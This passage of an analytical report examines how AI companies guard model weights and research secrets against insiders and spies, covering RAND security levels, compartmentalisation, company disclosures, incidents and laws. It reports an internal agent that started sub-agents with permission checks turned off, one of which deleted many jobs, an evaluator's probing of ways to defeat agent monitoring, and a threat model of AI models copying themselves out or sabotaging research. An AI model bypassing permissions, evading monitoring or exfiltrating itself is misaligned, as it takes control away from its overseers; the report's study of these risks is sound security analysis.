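For insights, level 3 adds background screening of new staff in relevant jobs, software that looks for unusual behaviour, and random checks of desks and devices. Staff may not use their own computers or removable drives for sensitive research. The company also restricts screenshots, blocks outsiders' view through the windows, and sometimes takes a computer apart to look for hidden radios or keyloggers, which record typing.

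At level 4, the restrictions start to affect employees' private lives. They must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel, and submit papers and some social media posts for review. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards may search them when they leave a secure area. Security staff look for suspicious patterns across building logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. People with powerful access must take holidays so that whoever covers for them may notice anything irregular.

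Level 4 also bans personal phones and other outside devices from secure research areas, and the most sensitive conversations take place in soundproof rooms. Metal shielding blocks radio signals, and noise on the windows makes it harder to listen from outside. At least two people must be present or give approval before anyone can access the most sensitive insights. The company also gives different people or groups slightly different versions of a document, known as "canary traps", so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever received it. For weights, level 4 adds investor vetting and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

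At level 5, the weights are kept on an isolated network, except for the copies needed to serve customers, and nobody may be alone with the weights. RAND calls for security equivalent to that for top secret government information, and for personal protection of executives and others who handle sensitive material. Work on the most sensitive insights requires a government clearance or an equivalent. Staff can't do this work remotely or discuss it outside approved rooms, and the company may require them to live on site.

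The table gives the first measure aimed directly at each channel. Choosing which measures count takes some judgement, since many general precautions also help.

| Channel | Weights | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders in the building | Level 2: guarded data centres | Level 4: sensors around the site |
| Former employees | None specific | Level 2: departure procedure |
| Careless talk and elicitation | None specific | Level 2: training, need-to-know sharing |
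| Bribed or coerced employees | Level 3: insider-threat programme, approval by several people | Level 3: monitoring, spot checks, formal compartments |
| Copying to a drive | Level 3: restricted interfaces | Level 3: ban on removable drives |
| Implants in computers | Level 3: searches for unauthorised devices | Level 3: inspection of computers |
| People looking at screens | None specific | Level 3: covered windows, clear desks |
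| Listening to conversations | None specific | Level 4: soundproof rooms, radio monitoring |
| Seduction | None specific | Level 4: reporting of relationships |
| Planted applicants | Level 4: stronger insider programme | Level 3: background screening; level 5: clearance |
| Pressure through investors | Level 4: vetting of investors | Same as for weights |

The protection against hidden recorders has a gap. A soundproof room doesn't stop a recorder inside it, and radio monitoring would miss a device that stores sound without transmitting it. RAND's level 3 for weights calls for routine searches of the premises, but the measures specific to insights don't include regular searches of meeting rooms. A company could easily add them, and the recorder that OpenAI's staff found behind a television suggests that it should.

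### Why level 3 doesn't stop every insider

RAND names insiders in its definition of security level 3, but it had in mind people with few resources. An insider working for an intelligence service can get equipment, money and advice on which actions leave a trace.

At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect confidentiality agreements, logged transfers and monitoring to make it harder for a recruited employee to collect material widely without detection. These measures wouldn't stop the employee from passing on what they need for their own work. Even at level 4, the researchers think planted staff would be difficult to detect, so they rely on limiting what each person can access. They consider the clearances at level 5 a more direct but still imperfect defence.

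RAND also asks for several independent layers of security: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If an insider had an even chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them would be 25% at level 3, about 6% at level 4 and 0.4% at level 5. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. An administrator who controls three layers may be able to switch off all three, so a handler would look for someone with that access.

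### How compartmentalisation works

The main defence for insights is to divide them up so that nobody knows everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing. A researcher on the team that chooses training data needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

Without compartments, an employee with a question about the recipe asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs the conversation, but any employee can still open the recipe. At level 2, the employee has to ask through her manager, and the head of the training team sends her a summary that answers her question.

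At level 3 the data and training teams become formal compartments with codenames, lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements. Someone in the training compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer and alerts the security staff because it is the first between the two teams. At level 4 two people must approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls all the data team's computers still can't read the training team's files. The requester's copy also carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

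At level 5, someone outside the training compartment doesn't know who works in it. A request for a summary goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical material. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive.

How much compartments help depends on how much a thief needs to steal. Suppose a company has five compartments and a foreign service has an independent one-in-five chance of recruiting someone in each. The service would have about a 0.03% chance of getting into all five, but about a 67% chance of getting into at least one. Compartments therefore protect a complete training process very well if it is made of many separate parts, but they do much less for a single valuable idea, because everyone in that idea's compartment knows it.

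Internal AI tools can undo the separation. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who has no permission to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about this. One solution is to give the assistant only the access its user has, but that makes it less useful.

Compartments also make research harder. Many good ideas come from combining results from different teams, but at level 5 people in the most sensitive compartments can't belong to more than one. Executives are also difficult to compartmentalize, since whoever decides which projects deserve more computing power will probably need to know about several of them.

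### What the experts disagreed about

The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2. For weights, they differed over the details of level 3 and much more deeply over levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. No public test could settle this disagreement, because the most capable states don't reveal what they can do.

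Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts this number sharply, for example to a few dozen or fewer. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND thought restricted interfaces could ease the conflict by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

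Experts' views on the physical security needed to protect research secrets depended partly on their careers. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists have probably seen more attacks of this kind, but their agencies don't have to compete for customers. The panel had only 20 people, so a few more from either group could have changed the overall result.

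The experts generally agreed that strong security would be expensive and that it was necessary for stopping states. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense.

### The cost in research speed

Neither study estimates how much slower research would become. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to notice the restrictions at level 3, though defence contractors and other regulated firms already work under similar ones. Levels 4 and 5 would be "a fundamentally different mode of operation". Level 4 bans AI coding assistants that run on an outside vendor's computers, so a company would have to host its own.

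How much strict security sets a company back also depends on its competitors. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival and strict security slows its research by a quarter, which is a guess. If the rival doesn't slow down, the company loses three months of its lead every year and has none left after two years, even if nobody steals anything. Without the security, it could lose most of the lead at once if a spy stole its best methods. A company might therefore refuse to adopt level 4 alone but accept it if its rivals had to do the same.

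Strict security might also drive away researchers, who would take what they know with them. Few people expect a job to require them to get permission for a holiday abroad or to live next to the laboratory. If a dozen senior researchers joined a competitor because of such rules, the company could lose more insights than the rules protected. Neither study weighs this risk against the risk of theft.

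Waiting also has a downside, because some of the measures take years, such as building a shielded facility, getting it accredited and clearing its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need level 4 or 5 to start planning now, even if they never complete the work. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was impossible at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from government security agencies.

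### A draft standard for level 5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn level 5 into detailed requirements. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The Task Force describes a technical group of 100 people that includes security engineers from those companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group is much larger than either RAND panel, and many of its members would have to put the requirements into practice.

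The online version, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), contains 43 requirements in ten groups. It adapts a general catalogue of security measures that the US government already uses. The first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan for them years in advance.

The SL5 Task Force's *security architecture* would have companies build their facilities to parts of the standard that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. Which parts apply depends partly on whether a company wants to protect only its weights and encryption keys or also guard against threats such as sabotage. The task force's *threat model* covers research and software as well as weights. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a distinct kind of insider, which RAND's ratings of human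 attackers don't cover.

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND studies, has called for a national effort to reach level 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If so, the 2024 scores for amateurs and small criminal groups will become too low, and companies may need the stricter levels sooner than the table suggests.

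The SL5 Task Force's *open questions* about the draft include whether suitable AI chips will be available in time, how separate secure areas can safely share power and cooling, and how to train one model across several sites. The draft requires each secure area for weights to stay within a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data its connections can carry to prevent anyone from sending the weights out. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on an encrypted drive. Even at the strictest security level, someone may therefore have to take a copy of the weights out of the building, and its safety would depend on the encryption and on who holds the key.

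## What AI companies do, and what they admit

RAND's security levels set out what a company would need to do to stop a given attacker. It is harder to find out what companies actually do, because publishing the details could help a thief. Most of the public evidence comes from company documents and journalists with inside sources. Anthropic has published more about its security than its competitors, which gives outsiders more to criticise, but a company that publishes nothing isn't necessarily more secure.

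### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter security as models become more dangerous. The company put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to protect model weights from most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies, but it covers only some insiders.

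Anthropic classifies insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" by what they can access, so the names are misleading. A basic insider can't get into the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to those systems or can request it for a limited time. A skilled hacker on the sales team who has no such access therefore counts as basic. Read literally, the definition of a sophisticated insider also covers technicians at a cloud company who can reach the machines that run the model.

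ASL-3's scope excludes sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a foreign state, the people who could most easily steal the weights.

Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before the standard took effect, according to its list of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor, but the change excluded an important group, employees with access who decide to steal without any foreign backing. RAND's level 3 is designed to stop these employees, so it is stricter than ASL-3 despite the shared number.

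Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected the model to add little to the harm they could already do. This makes sense for the danger that prompted the standard, which was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. A state with its own weapons laboratories would gain little from that help. The argument is much weaker for an insider, who might sell the file to someone less capable or post it online. It also ignores the model's commercial value.

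Despite the exclusion, Anthropic has a rule aimed at these people, which requires a second person to approve access to weights. But the standard covers only weights. Research secrets fall under a broader security programme, about which Anthropic has published much less.

The exclusion was still in place when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or the best state hackers. The admission is unusually plain, but it is also convenient because it makes the weakness look like the whole industry's problem, though Anthropic can't know its competitors' security in detail.

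Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computers at cloud providers whose security varies, and attackers are benefiting from better AI faster than defenders are. It also thinks that blocking other ways of copying a model, such as training a rival on its answers, will make stealing the weights more attractive.

### What Anthropic describes, and what it only planned

Anthropic wrote that preparing for ASL-3 involved adding more than 100 controls. One is two-person approval. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person must approve the request at that time. The permission then expires automatically. A dishonest employee would need an accomplice or a reason convincing enough to fool a colleague, and either way, there would be a record of the request.

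Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company recently reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Some such accounts therefore existed nearly a year after ASL-3 began, and the company did not claim to have removed them all. This may be compatible with the statement above, which suggests that nobody has permanent access, because access to a system doesn't always include permission to open the weights stored on it. The account holders would still be sophisticated insiders under Anthropic's definition.

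Anthropic also listed layered office security, guest management and secure destruction of old storage media. Its list of threats includes people who break into offices to plant surveillance devices and people who coerce employees, but it gave few details of how it deals with either. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range it had set itself.

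In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of security plans that it called non-binding. It intended to search its premises regularly for hidden devices, using specialist equipment, and to have testers try to get into its buildings. Staff would have different clearance levels, with separate permissions for sensitive material such as training techniques. A formal insider-threat programme would encourage staff to report risks, and Anthropic would use fake model weights as bait for thieves.

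Anthropic wrote that many of the measures on the list were already in place, but didn't say which. In its May 2025 report, it confirmed some, including two-person approval and decoys, but didn't mention room searches or clearance levels. Anthropic promised both and may well have introduced them since then, but it hasn't confirmed this.

The August 2026 report names ten controls on weights (listed at ai.rud.is), including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts and software that looks for unusual activity. All ten concern computers and accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but redacted the caveats and didn't reveal which six, so readers can't tell whether two-person approval, the most important of the ten against insiders, has a known weakness.

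Anthropic's securities filing warns of applicants with false identities and of pressure on existing staff. Companies list a wide range of risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that something could happen is weak evidence. The filing also states that fake applicants have already targeted Anthropic, which is stronger evidence because investors can sue over false claims of fact.

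### Incidents that tested the controls

In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection system and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had held back from general release. The problem went unnoticed for up to two weeks, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights.

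The August report also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been switched off for such contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. This applied to about 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms. They could use the models but not copy them. Still, "strict vetting" of employees is weak evidence about a company's insiders as a whole if other firms vet tens of thousands more people who have some access.

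Anthropic does much of its internal work with AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. An employee who wanted to steal research could tell an agent to look for it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that automated monitoring covered a large majority of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving models, but it might also detect misconduct by employees.

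One incident in the August report shows the limits of this monitoring. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions and believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no record to check. Anthropic might never have noticed a theft carried out the same way, because copying files does no visible damage.

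Anthropic checked all requests in one category of internal traffic but only 0.2% in another, which included agents using tools. If the system picked requests independently, an agent that made 100 requests in the second category would have had an 18% chance of having any of them checked. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing permissions. It says it had also extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents by the end of August.

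Outside software is another weak point. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on insider-risk jobs, describes a test by the security company Cathedral, which took part in Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities. Cathedral's AI agent attacked the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer and IT management. In less than 12 hours, it reached meeting notes, employees' pay and messages about the most advanced models. Anthropic replied that the test had affected a limited set of systems and that these didn't include weights or code.

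This was a hack rather than an insider theft, but pay records would be very useful to a recruiter looking for employees who might feel underpaid. The meeting notes contained some of what a spy would otherwise need a hidden recorder to get. Strong protection for the weights does little to protect research secrets that people discuss in ordinary office software.

### OpenAI's statements and its employees' warnings

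OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, calls for safeguards that are "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misbehaving models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to what developers should disclose, quotes the phrase. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't say which insiders it aims to stop, so nobody can check whether it has met its goal.

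OpenAI gave more detail in a June 2024 blog post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. It said that several people had to approve access to the storage holding research models' weights, and that its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses.

People who have worked at OpenAI describe a less careful company. In November 2026, Reuters reported that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had taken these concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, and thought a foreign government could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology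 fairly easily.

Their main example was OpenAI's code. The company kept most of it in a single store, or "monorepo", and anybody with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The sources said the store's size and complexity may have put off some thieves. AI agents can now search it quickly. Much of the company's research documentation was on GitHub, a site for storing code, and Slack, an office messaging service.

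OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all its code, the weights or other critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the sources told Reuters that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts could be true, because a store can hold most of a company's code without holding all of it, and "much of" the most sensitive work isn't all of it. The sources are anonymous, and former employees may have grievances, so their opinion that theft would be easy deserves some caution. Their description of the monorepo is more reliable, because several people gave it and OpenAI didn't deny that a shared store existed. If the description is right, the weights were probably much better protected than the research.

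In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, two people said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, had taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. One of them said that Sottiaux had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and that its recent actions show this programme is working.

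The company has changed its offices too. Constantin, summarising a *Financial Times* article from November, describes turnstiles, walled-off "tented spaces", and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms with different access rules. Prosecutors allege that an engineer got a recorder into an executive meeting room that he wasn't allowed to enter. If so, either these rules came later or somebody could get around them.

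### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google DeepMind bases its security plans on RAND's scale. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (2025) recommends security levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, rising to level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These levels are goals that apply once a model reaches a threshold, and the framework doesn't list the controls now in use. Linwei Ding's prosecution revealed more about Google's actual practice, including its physical security and its failure to act on transfer logs for over a year.

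Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, briefly addresses theft. If a model poses a critical risk that Meta can't reduce, the company will limit access to a small number of experts and protect the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition leaves Meta a lot of freedom. Meta's physical restrictions may be stricter than its policy. The *Financial Times* found that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and Constantin adds that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

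xAI stated in its risk management framework of August 2025 that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. The same month, it accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of copying confidential files before he left for OpenAI. If the accusation is true, one employee with a laptop did what the framework said a non-state attacker couldn't do, at least for some files. xAI may have meant only its weights and other especially important material, but then its claim is too vague to test.

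Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their best models, so a thief would want those weights only before release. Their research methods are still worth stealing, but the companies have published little about how they protect those methods from insiders. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand over their passports, which restricted their foreign travel. None of the American companies is known to do anything comparable.

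Sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They promised to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights, but the commitments don't specify how strong those safeguards should be.

### The evidence for each channel

The table sorts the main controls by the strength of the public evidence. "Documented" means that a company has published a description of the control and claims to use it already. "Reported" covers press and court accounts, including companies' statements to journalists. A dash means that the documents and accounts described above contain no such evidence.

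| Channel | Documented | Reported | Only promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable media | Anthropic: secure destruction of old media | – | – |
| Entry to offices | Anthropic: layered security, guest management | OpenAI: turnstiles, restricted areas; Meta: closed laboratory; Google: guards, cameras, badges | Anthropic: staged break-ins |
| Hidden recorders | – | OpenAI: staff found one | Anthropic: regular room sweeps |
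| Access to weights | Anthropic: two-person approval; OpenAI: approval by several people | – | Google DeepMind: stricter levels for more dangerous models |
| Access to research | – | OpenAI: separate stores for much sensitive code; Google: access limited by job | Anthropic: clearance levels |
| Travel and conferences | – | OpenAI: training on romantic approaches; DeepSeek: passports held | – |
| Hiring checks | – | Anthropic: "strict" vetting | – |
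| Departing staff | – | Google and xAI: searches of old logs | – |

The best-documented controls protect weights, which are also the easiest secret to defend. The evidence is weakest for controls on travel, hiring and departing staff, the channels through which research secrets are most likely to leave. For example, no company in the table has described a rule requiring employees to report paid invitations like the one the GE engineer accepted. Searching old logs after somebody has left may reveal a theft, but it happens too late to prevent it.

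No company in the table has publicly described blocking unapproved portable drives either, though at least one probably does. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard whose controls cover storage media, background screening and the return of equipment by departing staff. A certified company must apply each control or justify leaving it out. The certificate is therefore indirect evidence that Anthropic does something about all three, but not that it does enough to stop a determined employee.

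Companies also have a legitimate reason to stay quiet. Delaney and colleagues warn that a published account of insider defences could guide thieves, so they want companies to send it to regulators confidentially. They think current reporting on insiders leaves a safety gap, and suggest that companies report how staff are vetted, how many people have each type of access and how often employees break security rules.

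Companies have more reason to keep some of these details secret than others. Knowing which actions trigger an alarm would help a thief. But every employee, including a spy, learns on the first day whether personal drives work in office computers. Publishing rules like that would do a company very little harm and would let outsiders compare it with its competitors.

### Are the leading companies at level 3?

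In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's scale. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) names one person behind this judgement, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". RAND created the scale but isn't named as an assessor.

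Rosen's statement is an informed opinion, not backed by a published list of the measures each company has and lacks, but it fits the other evidence. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop insiders who can reach the weights, though RAND's level 3 includes stopping them. There is less public evidence about OpenAI's protection of its weights.

The *Financial Times* judgement concerns weights, and research secrets may be less secure. A company at level 2 of the research security scale by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already shares sensitive work only with people who need it. If employees could read the details of unrelated projects in OpenAI's monorepo, as Reuters' sources said, OpenAI fell short of level 2 in that respect. It may have restricted access since then.

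Even level 3 isn't designed to stop someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that AI companies could do "a lot more" and should be required to.

### Hiring from intelligence agencies

AI companies are spending more on counterintelligence staff. Ma cites figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data, on how many they have hired.

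| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. At those salaries, Anthropic's 33 hires would cost about $7 million to $17 million annually, far less than the hundreds of millions it can take to develop a leading model. Money may not be the main constraint, since a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security consultancy told Reuters that there aren't enough people with the right experience.

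OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company has also hired from the CIA, according to Constantin. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA head. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, sits on its national security advisory council. Board members and advisers can persuade executives to take a threat seriously, but they don't check logs or interview applicants.

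Job adverts give a better idea of the daily work. In early 2024, according to Huxiu, OpenAI was looking for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at up to $275,000. It is now advertising for a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at up to $500,000 before shares and bonuses. Anthropic's internal risk investigators follow up technical alerts, look for outsiders targeting staff, and conduct "sensitive interviews".

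These hires show effort, since a company wouldn't pay such salaries just for appearances, but they are weak evidence that the effort is working. When staff found the recorder, Nakasone had been on OpenAI's board for over two years and Mahairas had run its corporate security for a year. New investigators also can't do much without logs and limits on who can open what.

More investigators may also make employees less willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a leak investigation. Huxiu reports that security staff had opened the researchers' personal phones and found that the three had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. They all denied leaking anything and wrote in an open letter that such dismissals were destroying the company's open culture. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking rules on sensitive information,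 not for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right because the messages are gone. The case still matters for security because companies depend on employees to report suspicious approaches and colleagues' odd behaviour. Someone who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs over private messages may decide it is safer not to report a stranger's offer.

### Tighter access slows research

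Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. Rosen thinks companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can access to protect against states, and both would slow model development.

Anthropic has shown that a company can delay some research and product work to improve security. From April 2026 it made security a company-wide priority that overrode other work, including research, where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

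Such a drive has a clear end, which makes it easier to accept than permanent limits on access. If 1,000 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day waiting for approvals or looking for someone allowed to answer a question, the company loses about 330 hours a day, equivalent to more than 40 full-time researchers. Permanent limits cause this loss every day, and nobody can point to the thefts they prevent. Managers who are judged on how soon the next model is ready will be tempted to allow exceptions. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its remaining tasks.

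Anthropic's 2024 plans included the kind of restricted interface to model weights that RAND favours. If the secure way to run an experiment is also the easiest, few people will ask for an exception. There is no similar solution for protecting research secrets.

### Evaluators as insiders

Outside evaluators test whether a model is dangerous and whether a company's safeguards work. To do this properly, they need to see what employees see, so some now have access similar to an employee's. Each evaluator with that access is another insider who could be bribed, threatened or overheard.

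A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. ai.rud.is reports that this person found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. Anthropic also admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It left the details, which would be useful to an employee planning a theft, out of the public version of its report.

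A good evaluator is a valuable target because someone who has just tested a company's defences knows where they are weakest, possibly before the company has fixed them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, works with more than one leading developer, so a spy who recruited one of its staff might learn about several companies at once. Non-profits generally can't match AI companies' salaries or spend as much on their own security.

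Giving evaluators access probably adds little risk as long as companies choose carefully what they can reach. Adding five evaluators to the 50 employees who can read a sensitive document raises the number of possible leakers by 10%, but if 1,000 employees can already read it, the increase is only 0.5%. Evaluators usually need to run a model, read logs and question staff, none of which requires the ability to copy the weights.

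Applying the same rules to evaluators as to employees is hard because evaluators are supposed to be independent. A company that could search their phones or remove them at will could use those powers against someone who had found something embarrassing. Third-party vetting would reduce this problem. So would an agreement, made before the work starts, about which security breaches justify ending an evaluator's access and who decides whether one has occurred.

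## Government vetting, legal duties and their costs

A company that adopts security measures voluntarily can drop them. The European Union, California and New York have turned some of these measures into legal duties. Their rules mainly protect weights, and only the European ones include specific steps against insiders. The US federal government sets security terms for companies that sell AI to the military and otherwise offers help to companies that want it.

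### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still show in some other way that their protection is adequate.

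Under the code's security measures, a company states which attackers it aims to stop, and these must include insiders. It runs background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, and trains staff to recognise insider threats. It keeps a register of every device and place that holds the weights, admits only people who need to be there, and inspects the sites for unauthorised people and devices. It may use other measures instead if they achieve the same aims.

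The code doesn't specify how capable an insider the company has to stop, so Anthropic may well be allowed to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from its own standard. The inspections cover places that hold weights, so they probably leave out an executive meeting room like the one where OpenAI found a recorder.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by "internal or external parties". They may black out details that would endanger their security. The law doesn't set a minimum standard, so a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has complied. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles California's law.

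The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering physical security, theft and insider threats. Companies have to follow the framework only if their contracts require it. The act also requires the NSA to write an advisory "playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft.

| Law | Who must comply | Reporting stolen weights | Enforcement |
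|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | Within 5 days, for signatories | European Commission; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Within 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
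| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Within 72 hours, for serious incidents | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US defence act for 2026 | Companies with relevant military contracts | Depends on the contract | Contract terms |

California's reporting rule would not apply if an employee quietly handed a model to a foreign government, unless somebody was hurt as a result. The state laws and the EU code's detailed measures do little to protect research secrets because they focus on model weights.

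Congress has not imposed a general duty on AI companies to guard against insiders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would set out security testing for frontier models. Another bill would require developers to have certain models evaluated before release. Such an evaluation could show that a model is dangerous, but not whether a technician could steal a copy.

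### What the White House has offered

President Trump's main directive on this subject is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. It does not use the words "counterintelligence" or "superintelligence". A separate executive order of 29 September introduced "superintelligence" as the government's replacement for the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

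The June memorandum covers some counterintelligence work under other names. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies, which are free to decline. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and improving the physical security of data centres. Officials may also give companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive.

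The FBI, which investigates economic espionage, isn't among the agencies named to lead these partnerships. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the FBI was told to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. But the memorandum assigns that task to the "national security enterprise" as a whole, which includes the intelligence agencies, and mentions the FBI's director only as a recipient. A classified annex, due in early September, may include more about spies.

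Agencies can also cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. But those policies concern AI the government itself uses, so the ability to cancel contracts gives officials little power over how a company guards an unreleased model.

The administration has kept to this voluntary approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In October Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The force will contact groups including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). With an intelligence chief in charge, it could become a way to pass on warnings about spies,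 but the range of groups suggests that this isn't its main purpose.

### Full clearances

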